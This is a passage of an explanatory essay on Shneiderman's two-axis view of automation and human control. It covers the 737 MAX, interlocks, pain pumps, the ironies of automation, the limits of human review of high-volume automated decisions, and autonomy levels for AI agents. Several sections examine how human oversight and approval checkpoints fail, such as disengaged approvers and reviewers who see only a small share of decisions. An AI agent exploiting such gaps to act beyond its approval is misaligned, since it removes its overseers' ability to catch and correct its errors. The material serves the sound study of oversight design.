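| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Finds out afterward |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Each step up the scale leaves the person with less control or less information. The biggest change is between levels 5 and 6, where the computer goes from acting only if the person approves to acting unless the person objects. From level 7 on, the levels differ only in what the person learns about a decision the computer has already made. The phone camera has no obvious place in the table, because it makes many adjustments without asking, but the user can see the result and change it.

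In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers could then automate each stage to a different level. In a collision warning system, for example, radar gathers information and a computer analyzes it, but the driver decides whether to brake and presses the pedal. This is an improvement because a system can be highly automated in one stage and hardly automated in another. Within each stage, though, giving the computer more control still means giving the person less. Shneiderman also complained that the underlying message was still that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair, because the three researchers proposed the stages to help choose how much to automate, and their main criterion was the effect on human performance.

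The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) adopted six levels of automation for cars in 2014. In Shneiderman's summary, the driver does everything at level 0 and gets help with one function, such as steering, at level 1. At level 2, the driver's hands and feet can be off the controls at the same time. At level 3, the driver hands over safety-critical functions in some conditions, and at level 4 the car performs all of them, but only in certain areas and weather. A level 5 car can drive anywhere that a person can. The levels measure how much of the driving the car does, but not how much people can still control it. A level 4 car that passengers could tell to pull over and a control room could monitor would get the same rating as one with neither feature.

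Shneiderman admitted that he had printed the one-dimensional view in his own textbook. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive for planning development. When Shneiderman was writing, Google's guidebook for designers still advised balancing automation against user control, though it acknowledged that the two could work together "when done right".

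He worried that designers who believe in the trade-off would not look for ways around it. He also cited a long line of research on how hard it is to supervise automatic systems. People who can't tell what a machine will do next have to watch it closely, and they often perform worse as a result.

### Two axes

Shneiderman's alternative is a chart with automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis. The combination a designer should aim for depends on the task, and he doesn't think every system belongs in the top right corner, where both are high.

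High automation with low human control suits devices that have to act before a person could, such as airbags, pacemakers and some defensive weapons. It also suits automatic transmissions, because engineers understand the task well and it rarely varies. Since nobody can step in when one of these systems fails, Shneiderman wanted extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring after release.

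High human control with low automation suits activities that people want to master, such as playing the piano, riding a bicycle, baking or playing with children. A player piano can produce the notes, but having it play doesn't help someone who wants to learn. Software can still help with training or review.

The quadrant with low automation and low human control includes simple devices like clocks and mousetraps. It also includes land mines, so keeping a machine simple doesn't make it safe. A land mine can kill the wrong person without sophisticated software, and whoever buried it may be miles away.

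Shneiderman recommended the remaining quadrant, with high automation and high human control, for complex and poorly understood tasks in changing circumstances. People need control over these tasks because designers can't anticipate everything that will come up. Tasks can also move on the chart over time. Once engineers had standardized elevator shafts, for example, they could give the computer more of the work.

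Shneiderman also plotted cars, giving those of 1980 modest automation and high human control, and the self-driving cars of 2020 high automation and too little control. He hoped cars would have plenty of both by 2040. He suspected that cars in which passengers could read or sleep were more than a decade away, but driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025. Remote staff advise taxis that get stuck, an arrangement somewhat like the regional control centers he had in mind.

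Placing a car on the chart takes judgment, because Shneiderman had no measure of control or autonomy. He listed objective measures of both as future research.

People still use the chart. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a proposal for training schoolteachers, applies it to programs that write text or make images. Under the proposal, teachers get as much as they can from the software while keeping authority over consequential decisions, including the decision not to use it. This gives schools an alternative to banning the programs or letting them replace the teacher's judgment.

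### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marked two danger zones at the extreme edges of the chart, excessive automation at the far right and excessive human control at the top. Neither zone covers a whole quadrant. The overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing high automation with low control as "over-automation", and the reverse as "over-control". By that definition, pacemakers would count as over-automation and piano playing as over-control.

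Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail. They left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it, so a pilot whose plane kept diving had to counteract a system without knowing it existed.

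A better manual would have helped, but might not have been enough. Boeing had told pilots about the problem before the second crash. The crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, but could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. To control a machine, people need to be able to take over in the time available, as well as know which switch to use.

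Shneiderman's other case is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated it, warned against adding automation merely "because we can". Shneiderman blamed the name Autopilot for suggesting that the car could do more than it could, and he criticized the designers for letting drivers ignore warnings to watch the road. The problem differed from the one on the 737 MAX because Tesla drivers had a steering wheel and brakes and knew how to use them, but could easily stop paying attention. Shneiderman conceded that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do, and he listed this among his unsolved questions.

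Excessive human control is dangerous because it lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman thought designers should treat such mistakes as design failures, and he recommended interlocks, which block an action unless conditions are safe. A pilot can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol. Positive Train Control keeps train drivers from speeding around curves, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked while it is above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Software can similarly reject numbers outside a permitted range.

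An interlock removes an option that a person usually would never want but occasionally does. Shneiderman noted that badly designed interlocks can be annoying, as when cars lock their doors too often, but they can also be dangerous. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in a crosswind, with its weight on one side. For about nine seconds, the computer did not register that the plane was fully on the ground, and it blocked the reverse thrust and the panels that help slow the plane. The plane ran off the end of the runway and two people died. An interlock meant to prevent excessive human control had become a form of excessive automation.

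### A pain pump designed four ways

Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice. Each quadrant of the chart suggests a different design:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and hospital staff monitor the pumps |
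| Low human control | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals | A machine chooses the doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

The drip bag gives a patient in severe pain the same dose as a comfortable one. The sensor-driven machine adjusts the dose, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels.

Giving the patient a trigger solves that problem but creates a risk of overdose. The pump therefore has an interlock, typically a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours. As an illustration, a pump might deliver 1 milligram of morphine per dose, with a 6-minute lockout and a limit of 30 milligrams in any 4 hours. A patient who squeezed constantly would reach the limit just before the end of the third hour and then have to wait more than an hour for the next dose. With a 10-minute lockout, the patient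 could get only 24 doses in 4 hours and would never reach the limit. The trigger also provides a safeguard that Shneiderman does not mention, which is that patients who have had too much medication tend to fall asleep and stop squeezing. This safeguard fails if a well-meaning relative squeezes the trigger for them.

Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger and adds more automation. Software uses sensors and machine learning to fit the dose to the patient and the disease, while still preventing overdoses. Patients can get explanations of how the pump works and why it limits the medication. A hospital control center monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power failures, reviews records of what happened and collects data for the next generation of pumps.

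This design combines high automation and high control by giving people and machines different parts of the job. Patients know when they are in pain, the software can track every dose, and the staff can spot a fault that affects many pumps. Patients arguably have less control than they did with the plain trigger, because software now decides how much medication each squeeze delivers. Shneiderman's rating makes more sense if human control includes what the hospital staff can see and do.

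### Interfaces that keep people in control

People can't steer a machine if they can't tell what it is doing, so much of Shneiderman's proposal concerns displays and buttons. He called his design rules the Prometheus Principles, after the figure in Greek myth who gave people fire. There are six, and they develop the ideas about direct manipulation that he had defended against Maes:

- Consistent interfaces let users form, express and revise what they want.
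- Users can always see the objects and actions that matter to them.
- Actions are quick, work in small steps and are reversible.
- Each action gets informative feedback.
- Progress indicators show how things stand.
- Completion reports confirm that the job is done.

An elevator follows most of them. Shneiderman went through a ride step by step. Someone presses the up button and it lights up, so they know that the request went through. A display shows which floor the elevator has reached, which tells them roughly how long they will wait. A tone sounds and the doors open. Inside, they press another button, which also lights up, and watch the floors go by until another tone announces their arrival. (Many elevators do badly on reversibility, as anyone who has pressed the wrong floor knows.)

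Elevator passengers see almost none of the automation. Algorithms coordinate several elevators and reposition them according to the time of day and the number of passengers. The doors open only at a floor, and triply redundant safety systems stop the elevator from falling even if a cable breaks. Passengers don't need to control any of this, but firefighters and moving crews sometimes do, so they have override controls. Like the pain pump, the elevator gives different people the controls that suit their jobs.

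Shneiderman applied the same thinking to decisions about people. Researchers had worked hard on programs that explain afterward why they rejected a mortgage application. In Communications of the ACM, he suggested also giving people interfaces for exploring possible decisions, which would prevent some of the confusion. For example, an applicant might reduce the loan amount on the screen and see at once whether the answer changed. This would give applicants more than Jordan's 50 similar cases, because they could ask their own questions before applying.

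### Supertools instead of teammates

Shneiderman also wanted to change how people talk about AI. He thought that designers who imagine a machine as a colleague will try to make it humanlike. The contents page of his 2022 book, which the University of Maryland hosts on its website, pairs four common metaphors with four of his own:

| Common metaphor | Shneiderman's metaphor | Example |
|---|---|---|
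| Intelligent agent | Supertool | A music recommender with sliders for choosing songs |
| Teammate | Tele-bot | A surgical robot that a surgeon operates |
| Assured autonomy | Control center | The room from which NASA staff manage the Mars rovers |
| Social robot | Active appliance | A dishwasher |

The Next Web (2022) lists the sliders as an example of a supertool, along with checkboxes that narrow a search in an online shop. With the sliders, the recommendation algorithm stays the same, but users can indicate what they are in the mood for, so this doesn't have to be inferred from what they played last week.

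A tele-bot is a machine that a person operates, often from a distance. Surgical robots, for example, let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places, so here more automation gives the surgeon finer control. Shneiderman objected to calling such machines teammates because the surgeon is the one responsible for the operation. Other researchers dispute this, and some find the idea of a team useful.

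"Assured autonomy" means autonomous systems that come with evidence that they are safe. Shneiderman wanted these systems to also have control panels and supervisors. The Mars rovers combine high automation with human control. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock as it approaches. The rover makes such movements by itself, while a roomful of operators manages the overall mission. The rover runs unsupervised for minutes at a time but remains under human control over the course of a day.

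Shneiderman defended active appliances in *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay for policymakers in Issues in Science and Technology. He imagined an older person who has trouble clearing the table. AI researchers might build a robot to carry the plates to the kitchen, which he thought would erode the person's agency. He preferred a small dishwasher built into or beside the table, so the person could slide the plates in. He also praised Meals on Wheels, whose volunteers bring company as well as food, and suggested that algorithms could match volunteers with people they would get along with.

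A dishwasher works well for people who can load it, but someone who can't lift a plate might have more control over their evening with a robot that does as they ask. Shneiderman's criterion is whether the person can direct the machine, and a machine with arms isn't necessarily harder to direct.

His slogan for this was "Humans in the group; computers in the loop." He disliked the more common phrase "human in the loop" because it often implied that engineers accepted human control only grudgingly.

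### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

The program aims to produce systems that are "reliable, safe and trustworthy". Shneiderman defined these words by what the people around a system do. Technical practices, such as testing and keeping records, make a system reliable, management that builds a culture of safety makes it safe, and independent oversight makes it trustworthy. His first draft, dated February 10, 2020, said "trusted", but he changed it to "trustworthy" within two weeks because people trust some systems that don't deserve it.

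These definitions explain why a proposal about interfaces also includes advice for insurance companies. Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, listed 15 recommendations, five for each level:

- Software teams should keep audit trails and have tools to analyze them, adopt sound engineering workflows, verify and validate their systems, test for bias, and build interfaces that explain what the software does.
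- Organizations should have leaders who are committed to safety, hire and train people with safety in mind, report failures and near misses extensively, set up internal boards to review problems and future plans, and follow industry standards.
- Industries should have oversight from government regulators, accounting firms that audit AI systems, insurers that compensate people for failures, civil society groups, and professional organizations and research institutes.

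Many of these ideas come from aviation and medicine. Shneiderman wanted "a flight data recorder for every robot", so that investigators could learn what happened in failures and how people avoided disaster in near misses. He proposed monthly meetings about incidents, modeled on hospital review boards. Insurers could refuse to cover an AI system that didn't meet their requirements, much as they have pushed builders to follow codes on fire and flooding. To show what civil society groups can do, he cited the Algorithmic Justice League, which got large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years.

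He expected that software teams might say they can't do all this when innovation moves so fast, and he replied that products would be safer if companies stopped releasing partially tested software. Skeptics also worried that businesses under pressure would soon forget their commitment to safety. In Communications of the ACM, he answered that businesses could publish annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, though he granted that organizations might take years to mature. He reported the complaint that industry insiders dominate professional bodies and push for weaker standards, yet he hoped for help from research centers with industry support, among which he counted OpenAI.

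The 737 MAX shows how important it is for oversight to be independent. Aviation already had flight recorders, incident reports and a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which Shneiderman named as an example of the oversight he wanted. The agency certified the plane but delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. In his 2022 book, Shneiderman moved government regulation from the industry level to a fourth level of its own.

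### Working software

Elevators and cameras are mature products, and the best version of the pain pump existed only as a sketch. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and his group had built working software for cleaning data, exploring data and translating text, which are more open-ended tasks. *Agency plus Automation* (Heer, 2019) described this software and argued that the focus on full automation had led researchers to neglect systems in which computers enrich people's intellectual work. Heer's projects began years before Shneiderman's chart, and Shneiderman cited an earlier version of the paper as groundbreaking.

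The data-cleaning program Data Wrangler lets people tidy up messy tables without writing code. Suppose a column contains entries like "Burglaries in Ohio" and a user wants only the states. The user highlights "Ohio". That could mean several things, so the program might suggest three rules: take characters 15 to 18, take the last word, or take everything after "in". It then previews the results. For "Burglaries in New Mexico", the first rule gives "New", the second gives "Mexico" and the third gives "New Mexico". The user picks the third, and the program applies it to the whole column and saves it for next month's file.

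Heer, Hellerstein and Kandel (2015), in *Predictive Interaction*, called this a "guide/decide loop". The user guides the program by highlighting something, the program predicts what the user wants, and the user decides. They reported that some users in the field had become about ten times as productive. That figure deserves some caution because they founded Trifacta, which sold the software.

Users liked suggestions that followed their own actions but often ignored unprompted ones. *Amplifying Domain Expertise in Clinical Data Pipelines* reports that people using a more proactive version of Wrangler would often pass over a suggested change and then make the same change by hand, because they hadn't understood what the suggestion would do. The suggestions were correct but saved them no work, which supports Shneiderman's emphasis on making machines comprehensible.

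Heer's second program, Voyager, recommends charts related to the one an analyst is looking at. Analysts can fixate on one relationship in their data and overlook problems elsewhere, and the recommendations encourage them to look more widely. In *Agency + Automation*, slides for a talk, Heer (2018) reported that people using Voyager saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as people using existing tools, and interacted with more than twice as many. One user liked the suggestions but called them "spoiling", adding that "I start thinking less."

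The tests of the translation software come closest to measuring high automation combined with high control. As a translator types, the software suggests how to finish the phrase and the sentence, and it revises the suggestions to fit what the translator has written. Heer and his colleagues tested it with professionals translating from Arabic, French and German into English. Correcting a finished machine translation was faster than translating by hand and gave better results. Working with the interactive suggestions was slightly slower than correcting one, but the quality was higher still. The translators entered more than 99 percent of the characters using the program's aids, though they could reject any suggestion and type something else.

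Even so, some of the translators felt they had lost something. One said that the machine distracted from their own process "by putting words in [my] head". A translator can have the final say over every word and still end up with a sentence they would not have thought of, and might not have preferred, without the machine's suggestions.

Heer wrote of "balancing" automation and control, and he borrowed his central question from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who asked in 1960 where the best point lies on a continuum of ways to divide translation between people and machines. This is closer to the one-dimensional view, in which more automation means less human control, than Shneiderman's praise suggests. Heer also wanted researchers to look beyond speed and quality and measure whether people using partly automated software make decisions or passively accept them, and whether they gain or lose skills.

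## Are automation and human control really independent?

Shneiderman's chart puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a designer should be able to raise one without lowering the other. The phone camera shows this is sometimes possible. But people can control a machine in several ways, and automation affects some of them much more than others.

### Four kinds of control

Human control over a machine can mean setting its goal, choosing how it pursues that goal, seeing what state it is in, or vetoing or reversing what it does. An elevator passenger sets the goal by pressing the button for a floor, but has almost no say in how the elevator gets there, because the software decides that. Whether human control of an elevator is high or very low therefore depends on whether "control" refers to setting the goal or choosing how to reach it.

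Several of Shneiderman's other examples are just as mixed:

| | Sets the goal | Chooses the means | Sees the state | Vetoes or reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator passenger | Yes | Almost never | Floor display | Seldom |
| Resident with a thermostat | Yes | No | Actual and chosen temperature | Can reset it at any time |
| Dishwasher owner | Yes | Picks a program | Very little | Can stop it to add a plate |
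| Phone camera user | Yes | When they want to | Live preview | Can delete the picture and take another |
| Pacemaker patient | No, the cardiologist does | No | Almost nothing | No |

Whether automation reduces human control also depends on whose control is considered. Elevators used to have operators, who drove the car and lined it up with each floor. Automation removed all of the operators' control without reducing that of the passengers, who had only ever told the operator which floor they wanted.

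Choosing how to do a task is a special case, because that choice is part of the task. When a machine takes over one of these decisions, automation increases and a person makes one fewer decision, almost by definition. The phone camera still leaves users some control by letting them take decisions back. Someone who leaves the focus on automatic isn't choosing where to focus, but could.

The independence claim is most plausible for control that people could exercise, whether or not they do. The claim then depends on whether people can still use controls they have hardly touched for months. Researchers have studied that question for decades, and much of what they have found is discouraging.

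### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, describes how automation can make the human operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

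Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After watching a machine do this for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

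Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a machine's display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

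If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, even an alert operator can't use their own judgment to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, turned these observations into a general rule, the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. On Shneiderman's chart, a system that moves right, toward more automation, would also tend to move down, toward less human control, even if it kept all its manual controls.

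Shneiderman didn't deny any of this. He cited Bainbridge, and his list of difficult remaining questions included the loss of skills that people may need when automation fails. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies persisted.

Cars may be an especially awkward case, because engineers are automating them in stages. Kaber (2019) pointed out in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* that today's systems handle frequent, minor hazards and leave rarer, more serious ones to the driver. If drivers lose the skills to handle those hazards before engineers can automate that work, then for a time neither the driver nor the car will handle them well.

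This doesn't show that automation makes things less safe overall. Jordan was right that flying became safer as autopilots took over more of it. Pilots can be worse at taking over than they once were and still have fewer accidents, because they rarely need to take over. But the ironies of automation are evidence against treating a control that people don't use as equivalent to one they do use.

### One reviewer and 24,000 decisions

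Control also runs into a limit that has nothing to do with attention or skill, which is that people are slow. Suppose an insurer's software decides 24,000 claims a day and gets 24 of them wrong. (These numbers are illustrative.) A reviewer who spends 2 minutes on each claim can check 240 in an eight-hour day, or 1 percent of the total. If the reviewer picks claims at random, the expected number of errors among them is

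24 × 240/24,000 = 0.24 a day

or about one every four days. In those four days the software makes 96 mistakes, so about 95 get through.

Even this assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error on sight. Since only 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will typically approve hundreds of correct decisions in a row before reaching a wrong one, and by then may be approving everything. Checking all the claims would take 100 reviewers, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying the software. If the insurer grows tenfold, the reviewer will still find only one error every four days, out of the 960 that occur in that time.

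The insurer could say truthfully that a person can overrule any decision. That person never sees 99 percent of them.

Random checking is easy to improve on, and Shneiderman's proposals offer several ways to do it. If a program ranks claims by risk, and the riskiest 240 contain half the errors, the reviewer can catch 12 errors a day, 50 times as many as with random checks. But then someone has to check the ranking. Bainbridge raised the same difficulty about alarms, asking who notices when the alarm system isn't working. The insurer could set aside 40 of the daily checks for claims that the program ranks as low-risk. If the other 23,800 claims contain 12 errors, those checks will find one about every 50 days, so the insurer would need a long time to learn how good the ranking is.

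A better display might cut the time per claim to 30 seconds, which would raise the number of errors found by random checking to about one a day. Bainbridge doubted that displays would help, because operators don't watch them if the computer hardly ever fails. There is also a trade-off between automation and control, because people can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if it uses methods and speeds they can follow, even when other methods would work better. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extended Bainbridge's argument to the field's other usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also add to the problems they are supposed to reduce.

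Control centers work differently, because their staff can watch totals. Suppose the insurer normally rejects 5 percent of claims, or 1,200 a day, and the number typically varies by about 34 in either direction. If a software fault raises the rate to 6 percent, that adds 240 rejections a day, and the staff can spot the jump on the first day. They wouldn't notice 24 scattered mistakes, because that number is within the normal daily variation.

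Scattered mistakes are easier to deal with if they are reversible, because the people they harm can report them and have them corrected. A customer whose claim the software wrongly rejected can complain and get paid. Shneiderman noted that after flash crashes, in which trading algorithms caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes, market managers can often repair the damage if they have good logs of the trades. But a customer who receives money by mistake may not report it, and some mistakes, such as an overdose, can't be reversed.

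*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI agents. Because people can't approve every step as agents carry out longer chains of actions, it proposes human decisions at set points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. People would also review actions in batches and get help from other AI systems. Agents that prove reliable would need fewer approvals. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if Endsley is right, people will be paying the least attention to those agents when one makes a serious mistake.

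With these methods, a few people can keep a good deal of control over a highly automated system. They can choose which cases to examine, set the system's limits and shut it down. But they can't control most of its individual decisions, and a single axis for human control doesn't separate these two kinds of control.

### Interdependence

Before Shneiderman proposed his two axes, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) had also criticized the one-dimensional scales and proposed a different pair in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They split autonomy into self-sufficiency, which is how much a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, which is how far people let it act without outside control. In their terms, over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, and under-reliance means giving it less.

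Their example of under-reliance was NASA's early Mars rovers. NASA feared an expensive failure, so a large team of engineers micromanaged the rovers and left some of the rovers' abilities unused. Shneiderman used Mars rovers as a model of automation under human control, but in this case the engineers' control reduced the use of automation.

Even a good balance between automation and human control isn't enough if people can't tell what a capable machine is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues also rejected the idea that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. The owner of a household robot has the new job of setting goals and monitoring progress. They cited a "law of stretched systems", which says that organizations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. An insurer that gives its reviewers a faster display, for example, may well raise the daily quota and cut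 the number of reviewers.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) concluded that designers should concentrate on interdependence, meaning the relationships people and machines use to manage what they need from each other in a shared activity. Some of these needs are "hard", meaning the job can't proceed unless they are met. For example, a blind person walking with a guide dog needs the dog to see obstacles, and the dog needs the person to say where they are going. Other needs are "soft" because meeting them only makes the work go better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

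The method starts with a table in which designers list, for each step of a task, who could do it and who could help. Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee mug from another office. It can find its way alone, but it recognizes mugs only some of the time and can't open doors. Someone must open the door for it (a hard dependency), and someone could help it recognize the mug (a soft dependency). To get help with recognition, the robot has to send a picture, and the person needs a way to point at the right object.

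Designers then work out what each relationship requires in observability (partners seeing what matters about each other), predictability (anticipating each other's actions) and directability (influencing those actions). Observability and directability overlap heavily with the four kinds of control, but predictability is an addition. A person who can see and stop a machine still can't plan around it without some idea of what it will do next.

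For the mug, this is more useful than a level of automation or a point on Shneiderman's chart, because it tells the designer what to build. Johnson and colleagues used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams controlled simulated disaster robots, and their team finished first. One win doesn't show whether the method or the team's skill was responsible. The method is also easier to apply to a person working with one robot than to a reviewer facing 24,000 decisions a day, who needs something more like a control center. Because it produces no overall score, a regulator couldn't use it to set a maximum.

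### Can a computer be a teammate?

Johnson and colleagues wanted robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools and more like teammates. Shneiderman's 2020 draft responded to them by name, saying that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thought computers should support people by reducing workload, raising performance and ensuring safety.

In July 2021 Shneiderman made this argument at a National Academies workshop on human-AI teaming for the US Air Force. He said that only humans are legally and morally liable. He also stressed that computers have abilities people lack, such as superhuman sensors and huge databases, while people have empathy, humility and intuition. He worried that designers who think of a machine as a teammate will copy human abilities and neglect the ones that make computers useful. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* adds the risk that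 people will trust such a machine too much or, after seeing it make mistakes, too little.

His argument about responsibility is sound, but his opponents already accepted it. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate to machines. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) reports that contributors to the National Academies' study strongly believed in the benefits of teaming. On this view, an AI teammate should not take control from a person, and teaming doesn't imply that members have equal authority or responsibility, since human teams also have captains.

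Researchers could test the more interesting claim, about designers' habits, by giving two groups of designers the same brief with different metaphors. Critics have also objected to the examples that supporters of the tool metaphor choose. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) lists digital cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots as typical examples, and notes that the tool view has many supporters but is not the majority view. A camera is an easy case because it rarely needs to interrupt its user.

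A harder case is a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001, on which Johnson and colleagues based part of their model. When it was unsure of the terrain, it would ask its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" If no answer came in time, it decided for itself. Deciding alone could be sensible when the radio link is bad, but reckless near a cliff. Designers have to decide how long the robot should wait and what it may do afterward, whether they call it a tool or a teammate.

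### Why some researchers kept the levels

Endsley took the human limits more seriously than most people and still thought levels of automation were worth keeping. She and Kaber proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels, with occasional automation failures. While the automation worked, people did best when the computer carried out the chosen actions. When the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. The experiment reproduced Bainbridge's irony in a laboratory, and the researchers could hardly have found it without varying how much the computer did.

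Endsley's later model, in *From Here to Autonomy*, keeps the level of automation as one of several design choices, including the interface. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the framework he had helped create, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could answer some doubts about its usefulness.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, were ready to discard levels of automation because they questioned how well the concept predicts human performance and whether the existing data can guide design in complex workplaces. Another objection, which Kaber attributes to Neelam Naikar, is that levels describe who does each task but not who is able to do it. For example, they don't distinguish a photographer who leaves the focus on automatic from one whose camera has no other setting.

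Sheridan eventually agreed with the critics that the levels shouldn't dictate design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", and that the US categories for self-driving cars were a key example of levels that don't suit their context. The levels are easier to defend as an experimental variable than as a series of goals for engineers.

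### Rating AI agents by the user's role

Interest in levels revived when companies began selling AI agents that browse the web, write code and operate other software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined five levels by what the user does. They illustrated all five with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

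| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, and the two divide the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Pause it and request changes |
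| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources and data, and asks for passwords or permission | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues put autonomy and user involvement on a single axis, because they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. But they separate autonomy from capability, which preserves an important part of Shneiderman's argument. A developer with a very capable model can still choose to build a level 2 agent.

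They also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. One that can use many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the same two axes for companies in regulated industries. Neither axis is human control as Shneiderman understood it, because in this scheme control still falls automatically as autonomy rises.

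Other recent proposals are similar. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels unchanged and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts more promisingly by separating the authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how people and machines work together. It then combines all four into one five-level scale and aligns it with Sheridan and Verplank's. A program that starts a backup every midnight and follows a fixed script has the authority to start a task but not to break it into parts, so it fits poorly on a scale where authority broadens at each level.

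*Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's autonomy separately from the harm it could do. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. But the highest harm score goes to agents that can, for example, write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". Adding a confirmation step would therefore seem to lower both scores, so human control is counted twice and the scores aren't independent.

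The terms also vary between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents scales based on the user's role alongside others based on the agent's role or performance. "Consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of one of these scales, but to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will become disengaged and approve actions without thinking. They give the example of a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money on its own. A safety test might rate it as much less dangerous than a level 5 agent that needs no approval, although the risks would be similar in practice.

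They also sketched a way to measure autonomy, which partly answers Shneiderman's call for objective measures. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until it does. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed.

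This test would work for an agent that always stops to ask permission, since such an agent would get stuck without a user. But an agent that can finish alone, and also lets its user watch, interrupt and redirect it at any moment, would also be rated level 5. A phone camera that takes good pictures unaided would get the same rating as an airbag. The test measures how much help a machine needs, and Shneiderman also wanted to know how much control people have. To measure that, researchers could plant mistakes in an agent's work and record how many the users notice, how quickly they notice them, and whether they correct them.

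## Does the pursuit of autonomous AI displace workers and concentrate power?

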